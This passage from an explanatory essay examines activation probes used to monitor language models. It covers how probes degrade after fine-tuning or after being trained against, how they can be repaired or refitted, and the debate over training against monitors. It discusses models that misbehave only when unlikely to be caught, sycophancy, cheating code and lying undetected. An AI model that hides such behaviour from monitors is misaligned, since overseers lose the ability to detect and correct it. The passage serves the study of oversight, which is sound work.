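A probe can also lose accuracy when the model changes for reasons unrelated to the probe. Companies often compress a model to run it more cheaply, or fine-tune it for a new purpose, without updating the probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes to two open models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then applied the same probes after routine updates to the models.

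Compression lowered AUC by 0.05 or more for only 1.9% of probes, while fine-tuning did so for 43 to 54%, depending on the method. After fine-tuning, about one in seven probes had an AUC below 0.70. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for requests the model should refuse were the least. The refusal probes held up even after fine-tuning aimed at refusal, so retraining a behaviour does not necessarily degrade the probe for it.

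In most cases the information was still present but had moved. New probes fitted to the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost accuracy. Duan also repaired old probes without labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map $A$ from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to $A\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}$. By a fairly lenient standard (regaining half the lost AUC or reaching 0.70), this repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

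Reinforcement learning without a probe can also leave the ranking intact. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a probe fitted before training still distinguished between cases in models that had come to give the same verdict on all of them.

If a probe's AUC drops after a model is trained against it, some of the drop might be ageing that would have happened anyway. The fair comparison is with a model that had the same training without the probe. Wehner and Fritz made this comparison, and in their preference experiment, probes were least accurate on the model trained without one.

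### Holding probes back and making new ones

Held-out probes serve a similar purpose to neurons outside a BCI's decoder. The model wasn't trained against them, so a disagreement between them and the training probe is a warning that the training probe has stopped tracking the behaviour. Agreement is weaker evidence, because probes fitted to similar data may share a weakness, and the same change in the activations could mislead all of them. A held-out probe also stops being independent if engineers keep adjusting the training until the probe gives a good result, because they are then selecting models by its score.

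Retraining is the stronger check, but it needs correctly labelled examples of the misbehaviour. These may be rare if training has mostly worked, or if the model misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes for spam and dishonesty with between one and ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of ordinary examples raised the AUC by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of positive and ordinary examples. Having another language model write variations of the few real examples helped about as much as doubling their number, but too many variations made the probes worse.

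The number of examples a probe needs also depends on what it is for. Checkervarty (2026) found in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that about 80 synthetic examples were nearly enough to detect harmful replies or high-stakes situations, while detecting whether a model had followed its instructions took several hundred. About ten examples of one kind of failure gave half of the possible improvement in detecting that kind, but helped little with other kinds. For instance, learning to detect unjustified refusals did little to help detect replies that contradicted a document.

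Deception may have the same problem. *Honesty Is a Race* cites a study in which probes refitted after training could still separate code that cheated from honest code, while refitted probes for deception in general did much worse. An engineer with examples of the particular misbehaviour has a good chance of refitting a probe that detects it, but a monitor is most valuable for misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

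### Where the comparison with BCIs breaks down

Good control of a BCI is useful in itself, because the user wants the decoder to read them or at least to do what they want. A low probe score is useful only as evidence about the model. Ganguly and Carmena's monkey therefore succeeded when it mastered a shuffled decoder, but a probe has failed if its score no longer tracks the behaviour, even if the score looks just as good.

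A monkey learning to use a BCI sees the cursor and gets a reward, but its brain has no access to the decoder's weights. When gradients pass through a probe, training uses the probe's exact weights. Training can also change all of a model's connections, which may remove some of the limits that kept monkeys from learning difficult decoders in an afternoon. In simulations by Gurnani et al., networks that could change their internal connections learned even outside-manifold decoders almost perfectly. Using the probe's score as a reward is closer to what happens in a BCI, and in Fel and colleagues' experiments it damaged the probe much less.

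Engineers can also keep a copy of the model from before training, run the same text through both versions, and compare every activation. A neuroscientist can refit a decoder every morning but can't restore the brain to its state before practice, and usually records only a tiny share of its neurons. Engineers who compare the two versions can therefore diagnose a changed probe more easily than neuroscientists can diagnose a changed brain.

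### Whether to train on a monitor at all

Wehner and Fritz note that training against interpretability tools is nicknamed "The Most Forbidden Technique", after the title of a 2025 essay by Zvi Mowshowitz. The argument for banning it is that a monitor is useful because the model hasn't been trained to score well on it. Cundy and Gleave, who found conditions under which a lie detector made models honest, concede that their method never removes the incentive to lie undetected. They expect companies to use such methods anyway, to save money on human checking.

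Fel and colleagues argue for studying training against probes instead of ruling it out. Their best example is sycophancy, which they measured by how often a model abandons its answer when the user objects. One stage of training made a model more sycophantic, yet a language model classified fewer than 1% of the training replies as sycophantic, and removing suspicious examples barely helped. The researchers then penalised the model when its preference between replies depended on a direction in its activations associated with sycophancy. Sycophancy stayed near its level before that stage, and the model kept its gains on other tests, so a complete ban would have ruled out the method that worked. The original probe's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a new probe's AUC was perfect.

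They add that avoiding probes in training doesn't keep monitors reliable, because engineers who change the rewards whenever a monitor catches something are indirectly training the model against that monitor.

Much depends on whether another monitor still works. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20% of models would misbehave without extra training, and that training on a probe halves that share.

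| Policy | Models that misbehave | Share of these that a monitor catches | Models that misbehave undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never train on the probe | 20% | 95% | 1% |
| Train on the only probe, which then mostly fails | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Train on one probe and keep another that still works | 10% | 95% | 0.5% |

Training on the only probe makes the models behave better on average but leaves nine times as many undetected failures. With a second monitor that works, the same training halves the number of undetected failures. Engineers need labels that don't come from a probe to know which case they are in. They can get these labels for toxicity by reading the replies, but they may have none for deception about things that no one can check, which is where the argument for a ban on such training is strongest.

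### Monitors in late 2026

Companies already use monitors that read activations. Google runs probes on its Gemini models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bases some of its monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that such translation is proving tractable, while fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

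An outside review by METR (October 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was more critical of Anthropic's safeguards. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples withheld from the public version led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
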